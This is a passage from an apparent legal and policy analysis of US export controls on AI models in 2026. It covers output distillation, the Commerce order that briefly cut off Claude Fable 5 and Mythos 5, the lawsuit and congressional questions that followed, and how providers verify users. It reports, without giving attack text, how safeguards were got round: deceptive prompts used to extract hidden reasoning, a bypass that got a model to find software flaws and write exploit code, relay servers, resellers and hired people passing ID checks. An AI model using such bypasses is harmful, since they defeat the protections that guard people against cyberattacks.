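The government's best argument would probably be that the answers are information "necessary" to develop the student model, since the EAR's definition of technology doesn't require the item being developed to belong to the sender. But on that reading, private sales records would also become technology whenever someone abroad trained a model on them. Even if the argument succeeded, the answers would ordinarily be EAR99, because no control list entry covers model weights any longer, and most Chinese companies can receive EAR99 technology without a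 license.

Any release would also have no obvious date or recipient. The figures in Anthropic's June letter come to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer, so only someone who can connect the accounts can see the campaign. When a laboratory buys transcripts from a reseller, the people who wrote the prompts may have had no part in the distillation.

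BIS could broaden the test to find a release once a customer had collected enough answers to reproduce a substantial part of a model. The same answers would then be a release to an AI laboratory but not to a bank, and the provider might not know for months which kind of customer it had. A limit on the number of exchanges would be clearer, but a foreign bank's customer-service system might have more than 100,000 in a day, while the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers.

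The other option is to treat all access as a release because any user might be distilling the model. This would conflict with BIS's position on potential access and object code, and it would require licenses for millions of people because a few companies distill models.

Any of these rules would also require the provider to get the license, even though fraudulent customers had deceived it. That would be hard to justify if the provider knew nothing, but easier if it had noticed the pattern and kept selling.

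### Contracts, trade secrets and the Entity List

A contract can forbid certain uses of a model's answers regardless of what the answers reveal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. In April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described the attacks reported by American companies as violations of the companies' terms of service. But these terms are hard to enforce, because a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a customer using a stolen credit card, and a laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms.

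Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for three different things: breach of contract, fraud with fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' data. The distinction is useful because fraud and the misuse of customers' data would be wrong even if nobody trained a model, and other laws can deal with them. Training on honestly bought answers is much harder to condemn, particularly for AI developers that trained their own models on other people's copyrighted work. Critics quoted in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for this reason.

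Trade-secret law may apply in some cases. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain a secret, but reverse engineering is not. A provider has a weak claim over ordinary answers because it sells them to the public. Its claim is stronger for hidden reasoning traces, which it tries to keep from customers and which a distiller has to extract with deceptive prompts. In July 2026, US Commerce officials warned Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

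BIS can also put a distiller on the Entity List. That would restrict the company's supply of American items, including chips, but API answers still wouldn't count as items. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic still attributes millions of exchanges to it in mid-2026. Listing therefore seems more useful for punishing distillation than for stopping it.

### The measures of 2026

The federal government relied mainly on warnings and cooperation. According to ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo in April accusing China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns. In the memo, the administration committed to helping companies build defenses and to holding foreign actors accountable. In June, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that export controls did not cover unauthorized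 distillation at scale. In mid-November, Reuters still described distillation as "not illegal".

The September advisory recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could be effective, but an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why.

Providers have gone further themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) clarifies that this figure counts reasoning tokens, so it doesn't measure how much less distillers learn. Anthropic summarizes Claude's reasoning, stops new API accounts from editing the conversation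 before that reasoning, and uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, according to 许, and Anthropic has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

These defenses can catch a campaign that the release test misses, because they use patterns across many requests and accounts. But they protect only the company that uses them. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable 5's cyber abilities and switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model, because those models had weaker safeguards. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) was already pessimistic in July about stopping distillation. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that by late November, tighter blocks at OpenAI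 and Anthropic and new limits on Chinese laboratories' access to chips were delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the blocks caused.

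## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to a commercial AI model for the first time. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter about both, and that night Anthropic turned them off for everyone.

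### The letter of June 12

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It told the company to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports and deemed reexports and applied "until further notice".

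Lutnick tied each part of the requirement to a definition in the EAR, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic needed a license to send or take a model abroad, to transfer it once it was abroad, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including one of its own employees. It could apply through BIS's usual online portal. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under ECRA, a willful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

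These terms refer to sending, taking or releasing "the model", not to using it over an API. Anthropic doesn't obviously do any of those things when it answers a prompt from Toronto. A company that relied on BIS's cloud opinions could have read the letter as a ban on sharing the weights that didn't affect its subscribers.

Anthropic instead understood it as an order to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government evidently meant the same thing, because when Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later, he wrote that he would "permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

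The order's terms allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A customer's lawsuit later alleged that BIS had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute was among those that lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it was evaluating at the time.

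### Two accounts of the trigger

The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past one of Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would identify flaws in software.

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the order as a last resort when it refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

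Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reported that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

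If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular help from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

But the comparison with other models doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. An official who learned that someone had bypassed one safeguard could reasonably worry that someone else would bypass the rest, even if the first bypass had revealed nothing important.

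The order also covered Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. A bypass of Fable 5 doesn't explain that, but an earlier dispute may. In the weeks before the order, officials had become concerned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They considered export controls then, but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

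### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's staff met with officials almost daily after the order. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in the letter's annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption let Anthropic restore access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

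The exemption had an odd result. An American company is not a foreign person, so the order did not require Anthropic to get a license to serve one, except perhaps because of the company's foreign employees. But Anthropic had turned the models off for everyone, and it restored Mythos 5 only to organizations the government had approved. The annex therefore determined which Americans could use the model.

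Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a license but still needed one for Fable 5. This difference makes some sense for outside customers, since the government knew who would get Mythos 5 and couldn't know who would use Fable 5, but it makes little sense for the company's own staff.

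In a third letter, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter didn't define either condition or give Anthropic a right to a hearing or an appeal.

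Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to the company, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1.

### How an is-informed letter works

Because an is-informed letter goes privately to one exporter, BIS can act before the goods leave, without waiting for public comments. The exporter then can't claim it didn't know about the risk.

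Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters name particular customers and often come before broader public restrictions. A typical letter might tell a manufacturer that it needs a license to ship a certain machine to a certain Chinese factory. The machine is clearly an item and shipping it is clearly an export, so the letter changes only the answer to the third license question, whether a control applies.

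The June 12 letter also depended on disputed answers to the first two questions. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before claimed control over a whole model, as opposed to its weights or code, or treated access to a model as an export. The letter's effect on ordinary users depended on access being a release or some other kind of export, which is doubtful.

The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of them work directly with the weights, and giving weights to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export if weights count as technology. Rozenshtein points out that the order could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

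### The rule on military intelligence

Lutnick cited two sources of authority for the order. One was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a license for specific exports, reexports or in-country transfers of any item subject to the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk" that it will reach a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Military-intelligence users are bodies such as the intelligence branch of a foreign army.

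Lutnick wrote in the letter that there was an unacceptable risk that such users would deploy the models or obtain them by diversion. But he gave no facts to support this, and Harvard Law Review notes that he didn't identify any military-intelligence use the models made possible. Canada isn't one of the countries, and a Canadian who uses Fable 5 to write advertising copy has no apparent connection with military intelligence anywhere.

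The government's best answer is that "diversion" includes obtaining an item through someone else. A buyer in Singapore can forward chips to China, and someone who claims to be in Singapore can open an AI account for a user in China much more cheaply. Two days before the order, Anthropic had complained of large numbers of fraudulent accounts in a letter to two senators about Alibaba. If BIS had required licenses only for users who admitted to being in China or Russia, it would have achieved very little.

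That is a good reason to go beyond the listed countries, but it doesn't justify a rule based on nationality. An American can open an account for a Russian intelligence officer as easily as a French citizen can, yet the order required no license to serve Americans. The same reasoning would let BIS use § 744.22(b) to ban worldwide exports of anything that is easy to pass on, which is hard to reconcile with a power over "specific" exports. The government could reply that an order about two named models is specific. But BIS could have targeted the risk more precisely by requiring licenses for listed countries and for customers whose identity Anthropic couldn't establish.

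Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls it "without precedent" to impose a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which requires the Commerce Department to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section allows the department to use interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required. Unlike § 744.22, it isn't limited to military intelligence or a list of countries, so it fits a worldwide order much better.

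But Congress meant these controls for technologies the government has first identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Commerce doesn't appear to have done this for Anthropic's models. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. He said BIS doesn't necessarily use the same interagency process for is-informed letters as for license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review (S&P Global, 2026).

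Kessler's explanation seems adequate for § 744.22(b), but section 4817 requires a different interagency process to decide whether something is an emerging technology. Interim controls don't replace that decision, because in the statute they are one way to regulate a technology after the government has identified it. The government could argue that they would be useless in an emergency if it had to complete a public consultation first, which is a sensible practical point but doesn't change the order the statute sets.

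Commerce also can't easily combine the two authorities, because citing both in one letter doesn't remove the limits of either. BIS can act in an afternoon under § 744.22(b), but only against a particular kind of risk. Section 4817 has no such restriction, but it requires a process that takes months.

### The broader arguments for and against the order

The government would probably have a stronger case if it defended the order as a temporary response to an emergency. A public model had the underlying ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, someone had got past one of its safeguards, and officials couldn't quickly tell how much further others might get. If the government was wrong, customers would lose a product for a few weeks, whereas waiting might have allowed irreversible attacks. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security risks. ECRA's statement that "export" *includes*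 certain transactions leaves some room to argue that Congress didn't limit the department to the definitions in the EAR.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier, but he wanted it to depend on third-party assessments and include protection against political favoritism. The argument from urgency is a good reason for Congress to create an emergency power, but it is weaker as evidence that Congress had already created one in a statute about exports.

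Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer that BIS didn't already have power over remote access, since otherwise the House would have had little reason to pass the bill. This inference isn't strong by itself, because a vote in one chamber doesn't change the law and members may have wanted only to remove doubt. But the bill is consistent with what BIS had told companies since 2009, and members couldn't have been taking sides in the dispute over the order because it didn't begin until June. Together, the bill and the opinions are good evidence that Commerce departed from the accepted reading of the law.

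Some critics suspected the order was a punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

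Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's separate measures against Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In another case, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

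Neither ruling shows why Lutnick sent the June letter. Amazon's report gave the government a reason unrelated to the Pentagon. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of approved partners, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers another legal tool the government might have used, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the Treasury Department uses for sanctions. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, so using IEEPA would have avoided much of the argument over the word "export". But Congress barred the use of IEEPA to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, so it would have struggled to act as quickly.

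### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court. It was negotiating with the government and had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, so it had strong reasons to settle the matter quickly.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. The company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction against enforcement. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

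Legion alleged that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). People normally challenge federal agencies in court under the APA, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency hasn't properly explained. An agency that reversed a 17-year-old position in an unpublished letter would usually be vulnerable to such a claim.

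But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts functions performed under ECRA from most of the APA, including its public comment requirements and judicial review provisions. That would have been a serious obstacle to Legion's APA claim.

Judges can still hear constitutional claims and, sometimes, claims that an official acted wholly outside the powers Congress granted. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington heard a claim of the second kind against the Commerce Department under an earlier export statute with a similar exemption. Such claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency has acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific statutory prohibition. Legion could have had the better reading of "export" and still lost, because ECRA doesn't specifically forbid Commerce to treat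 access as an export.

This may explain why Legion also invoked IEEPA, although Lutnick hadn't cited it in the letter. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. IEEPA contains a specific prohibition on controlling such materials, but Legion would first have had to persuade the court that the prohibition applied to an order issued under ECRA.

The government could also have argued that Anthropic caused much of the harm by turning the models off for everyone. That would have been a reasonable reply to Legion's complaint about its American staff, but not to its complaint about its developers in Canada, whom the order covered directly if access is an export.

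Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided any of this, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that nothing was left to decide. Legion could have replied that Commerce had expressly kept the option to reimpose the order.

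### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Rep. Liccardo, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding, whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying an emerging technology, whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and what it would take to end the restrictions. They requested answers by June 26, the date of Lutnick's second letter.

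Kessler answered some of these questions when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

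Anthropic says researchers at the center Kessler referred to tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler's and Anthropic's statements could both be true, since the center might have considered the safeguards strong but the remaining risk too high, or formed its opinion only after the order. The government hasn't published the assessment behind the order, so outsiders can't tell whether its own experts supported the order.

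Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to cooperate. Kessler, who runs export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in President Trump's executive order of June 2. That order set up a framework for voluntary government review of models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler's answer makes it hard for companies to treat participation as voluntary.

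Other members objected to making policy by private letter. Kessler said he didn't think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Yet when asked whether the administration would establish public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

On August 3, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the June 12 order (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). This is weak evidence by itself, since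 share prices move for many reasons, but a foreign company that lost its main AI tool on a Friday evening would have good reason to arrange a backup.

The senators asked whether the government would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and under what authority. They also asked what legal basis the government has for telling a company to modify its model under threat of such controls, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. It is unclear whether they or the House members received a written reply.

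### The law after the withdrawal

In practice, Commerce was able to take a widely used American product offline within hours, and Anthropic agreed to new commitments before it could bring the product back. The department didn't have to prove that access is an export, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong. Another developer that received the same letter would probably comply.

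Because Lutnick withdrew the order and Legion dropped its suit, no court decided whether using a hosted model is an export, whether § 744.22(b) can support a worldwide requirement, or whether section 4817 allows interim controls on a technology that the government hasn't formally identified. When Commerce lifted the restrictions, it said only that Anthropic no longer needed a license and did not renounce its position.

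Other companies therefore don't know how far the government's reasoning extends. On the broad reading described by Mayer Brown, an AI provider might need licenses for foreign customers who use its models remotely and for foreign staff who maintain them. On the narrow reading, BIS was concerned only with what these two models could do in a cyberattack. The narrow reading seems more likely to reflect what officials wanted, since they didn't try to restrict foreign use of AI generally. But the letter's wording fits the broad reading better, because it required a license for the models themselves, whatever the user asked them to do.

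The uncertainty also affects customers. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, notes that an 18-day shutdown is longer than the outages for which service contracts usually provide credits, but shorter than those that might allow a customer to terminate. It advises customers to negotiate specific terms for government-ordered shutdowns and to make sure they can switch to another model.

BIS could make its position clearer without naming a company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have a permanent place on the control list, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. All developers would then know which models were controlled. But BIS would still have to show that a provider exports a controlled model by answering a foreign user's prompt.

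## Finding out who the user is

Even if BIS or Congress decided that using a model is an export, the provider would still have to find out which of its users needed a license. Under the deemed-export rule, that depends on where each person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, and few websites ask for that information.

### Employers and universities

An employer can usually determine a worker's nationality for deemed-export purposes. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* confirm that the most recent citizenship or permanent residency normally counts, even for someone who keeps an earlier citizenship. In doubtful cases the employer can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

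Some employers worry that equal-employment rules stop them from asking about citizenship. BIS replies that the information normally comes from a résumé or background check. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that Form I-129, the visa petition employers file for some foreign workers, also includes a deemed-export certification.

A university has similar records for its researchers but often needs them less, because the results of fundamental research are outside the EAR. Military projects can require records of past citizenships too. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A French engineer who used to be an Iranian citizen therefore counts as both French and Iranian under the ITAR.

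To tell whether it needs a license, a firm sometimes has to know a person's employer as well as his nationality. In one of BIS's examples, an Indian on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List joins an American firm's training program. The firm needs a license even for technology that it could share freely with other Indians, because BIS treats sharing it with him as a release to his employer. In a training program, the firm can at least ask him where he works.

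### What a provider knows

An AI company may know a customer only by an email address and a card number. R Street, a Washington think tank, points out that users are not asked their nationality when they register, which helps explain why the June order led to a worldwide shutdown. The order exempted green-card holders and refugees in the United States, so even reliable citizenship data would not have been enough to identify whom it covered.

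Providers do collect other facts, mostly to prevent fraud:

| Evidence | Nationality | Location | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card and billing address | Very little | Where the customer banks, which may not be where they are | At most, the name of the company that pays |
| Network address | Nothing | Where the last server in the chain is | Sometimes the name of a company's network |
| Phone number | Nothing | The country that issued the number | Nothing |
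| Driver's license and selfie | Usually nothing, since foreign residents can get licenses | Where the person lived when they got it | Nothing |
| Passport and selfie | One citizenship, though perhaps not the latest | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company registration number | Nothing about the staff | Where the company is registered | The company's legal identity, but often not its ultimate parent |

Even a passport can be misleading. If the Canadian in Ohio gets a green card, he is no longer a foreign person, but his passport is still Canadian. Payment details can be just as ambiguous, since a Chinese student in London might well have a card from China's UnionPay. According to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), by October 2026 Claude's payment page offered UnionPay and let customers choose China as their billing region, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China.

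Most identity checks aren't designed to establish citizenship. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a driver's license as acceptable ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* also lists residence permits and employment authorization cards, which reveal more about immigration status, but the company requires only that the document show a name, date of birth and photograph. OpenAI has also screened new accounts against sanctions lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. This screening can flag names on those lists, but it doesn't establish a user's citizenship.

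### Citizenship, location and the parent company

A control on access could use any of three tests. Its aim might be to keep advanced AI from organizations that the Chinese government can direct, which is roughly Anthropic's stated reason for its own restrictions.

Citizenship is weak evidence of whom a person works for. A citizenship test would wrongly admit an American who works for a military laboratory in Beijing and wrongly exclude a Chinese doctoral student in Boston who studies bird migration. If it covered all foreigners, as the June order did, it would also exclude the Canadian in Ohio. Any user who passes can also forward the model's answers to someone who wouldn't, as R Street notes, although the other tests have the same problem.

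Location is much easier to check, but a location test would wrongly admit a Chinese company's office in Singapore and anyone in China who hides their network address, and it would wrongly exclude an American journalist in Shanghai. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, the policy researcher Qian writes that she can use Claude from mainland China through a Singapore server without triggering an identity check. She also reports that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. That is at most a hint of how much use comes from elsewhere, because Singapore has many programmers of its own.

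The third test asks where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. It fits the aim best, because a government can put pressure on a parent company wherever its subsidiaries are. But it doesn't cover a Chinese officer with a personal account, because the officer has no parent company. A company can also move its headquarters to avoid the test. And the test would wrongly exclude a European carmaker with a passive Chinese majority shareholder.

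Anthropic added an ownership test to its regional blocks in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organizations under the control of jurisdictions such as China, wherever they operate, including any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. If a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a startup, its economic share of the startup is only 36 percent, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. Anthropic's broader language about control probably covers this case, but applying it requires identifying the holding company.

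### A Singapore subsidiary and its reseller

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns all of a logistics firm in Singapore. The firm's chief programmer, a Malaysian citizen, buys Claude access from a local reseller, which sends her requests to Anthropic through its own account.

She passes a citizenship test that excludes only Chinese citizens, but fails one that excludes all foreign persons, as does every Malaysian programmer at a Singaporean bank. Neither result has anything to do with Shenzhen. She also passes a location test without deceiving anyone, because she is in Singapore, where Anthropic sells Claude.

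The firm fails the parent-company test, but Anthropic can apply that test only to the customer it knows about, the reseller. If Singaporeans own the reseller, its registration number, payment card and network address look fine.

The reseller has probably breached its contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid unapproved resale, make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and require them to help verify their identity and use of the service. They also forbid giving access to anyone when US law prohibits it, but that clause adds little here because, under the usual reading of the EAR, the Singapore firm has received no item. Anthropic can close the reseller's account if it discovers the arrangement, but the contract doesn't help Anthropic discover it.

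An approved reseller, such as a large cloud company, could check its own customers' ownership. But Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services including Microsoft Azure, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*). *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by expanding its detection measures. These reports came about ten months after the ownership rule, so the rule clearly did not prevent such access on its own.

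### Identity checks and trusted access

R Street notes that the legal duty to "know your customer" comes from banking law and doesn't apply to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted similar checks anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. A company spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

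The companies check much more carefully before they relax a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations for work such as analyzing malware. Applicants verify their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to reply in two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks on computer systems. They need evidence such as professional accreditation or a redacted test report, and they can have up to 75 users.
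- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Approval normally covers only work on the organization's own systems. A security firm can apply separately to serve customers, but its staff must operate the model and review what they deliver, and customers can't see the raw output. This limits the forwarding problem because the firm has to decide what each customer receives.

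OpenAI has comparable programs for biology and cybersecurity. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and controls against misuse by insiders. OpenAI first offered its specialized biology model only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Individual members of the cybersecurity program have needed a physical security key or similar hardware since September 1, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. The requirement makes accounts harder to share or lose. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application for OpenAI's enterprise cyber program, says the checks won't prevent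 all misuse.

The published requirements for these programs concern identity, employer, purpose and security, and don't mention citizenship. They seem better suited to the danger than a nationality test, because a Canadian who defends a hospital's network is a safer user than an American who plans to extort it. The checks are also practical because relatively few people apply. A provider that spends two weeks checking a team of 75 is doing something like what an employer does with its staff, but it couldn't do the same for every ordinary user.

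### Evidence of evasion

Chinese customers can buy access through "transfer stations", which are servers outside China that pool many accounts and forward requests. The provider sees the relay's network address instead of the user's. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these relays in eight days of scanning data, and that its count later passed 80,000. No hosting company had more than about 11 percent of the first 10,867, so one cooperative company couldn't shut down the system. These figures count servers, some of which may have few customers, but the researchers also found more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to just 304 relays.

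Qian describes a supply chain in which different businesses provide phone numbers, payment cards, accounts and relays. When AI providers added a check, someone began selling a way around it. Access often costs about 10 percent of the official price, partly because sellers split subscriptions among several users or pay with stolen cards, and some may sell records of their customers' conversations. So the blocks haven't made Claude more expensive for many users. The trade is also fairly open. In one Beijing office building, about six of 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

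Selfie checks are harder to fake, so some sellers look for real people. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) describes a viral post by a man who said he rode a motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra to pay villagers to pass Claude's identity check. Nobody has confirmed the story, but a Hong Kong news outlet found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan each. Such an account would pass a citizenship test because the document and the face are both genuine.

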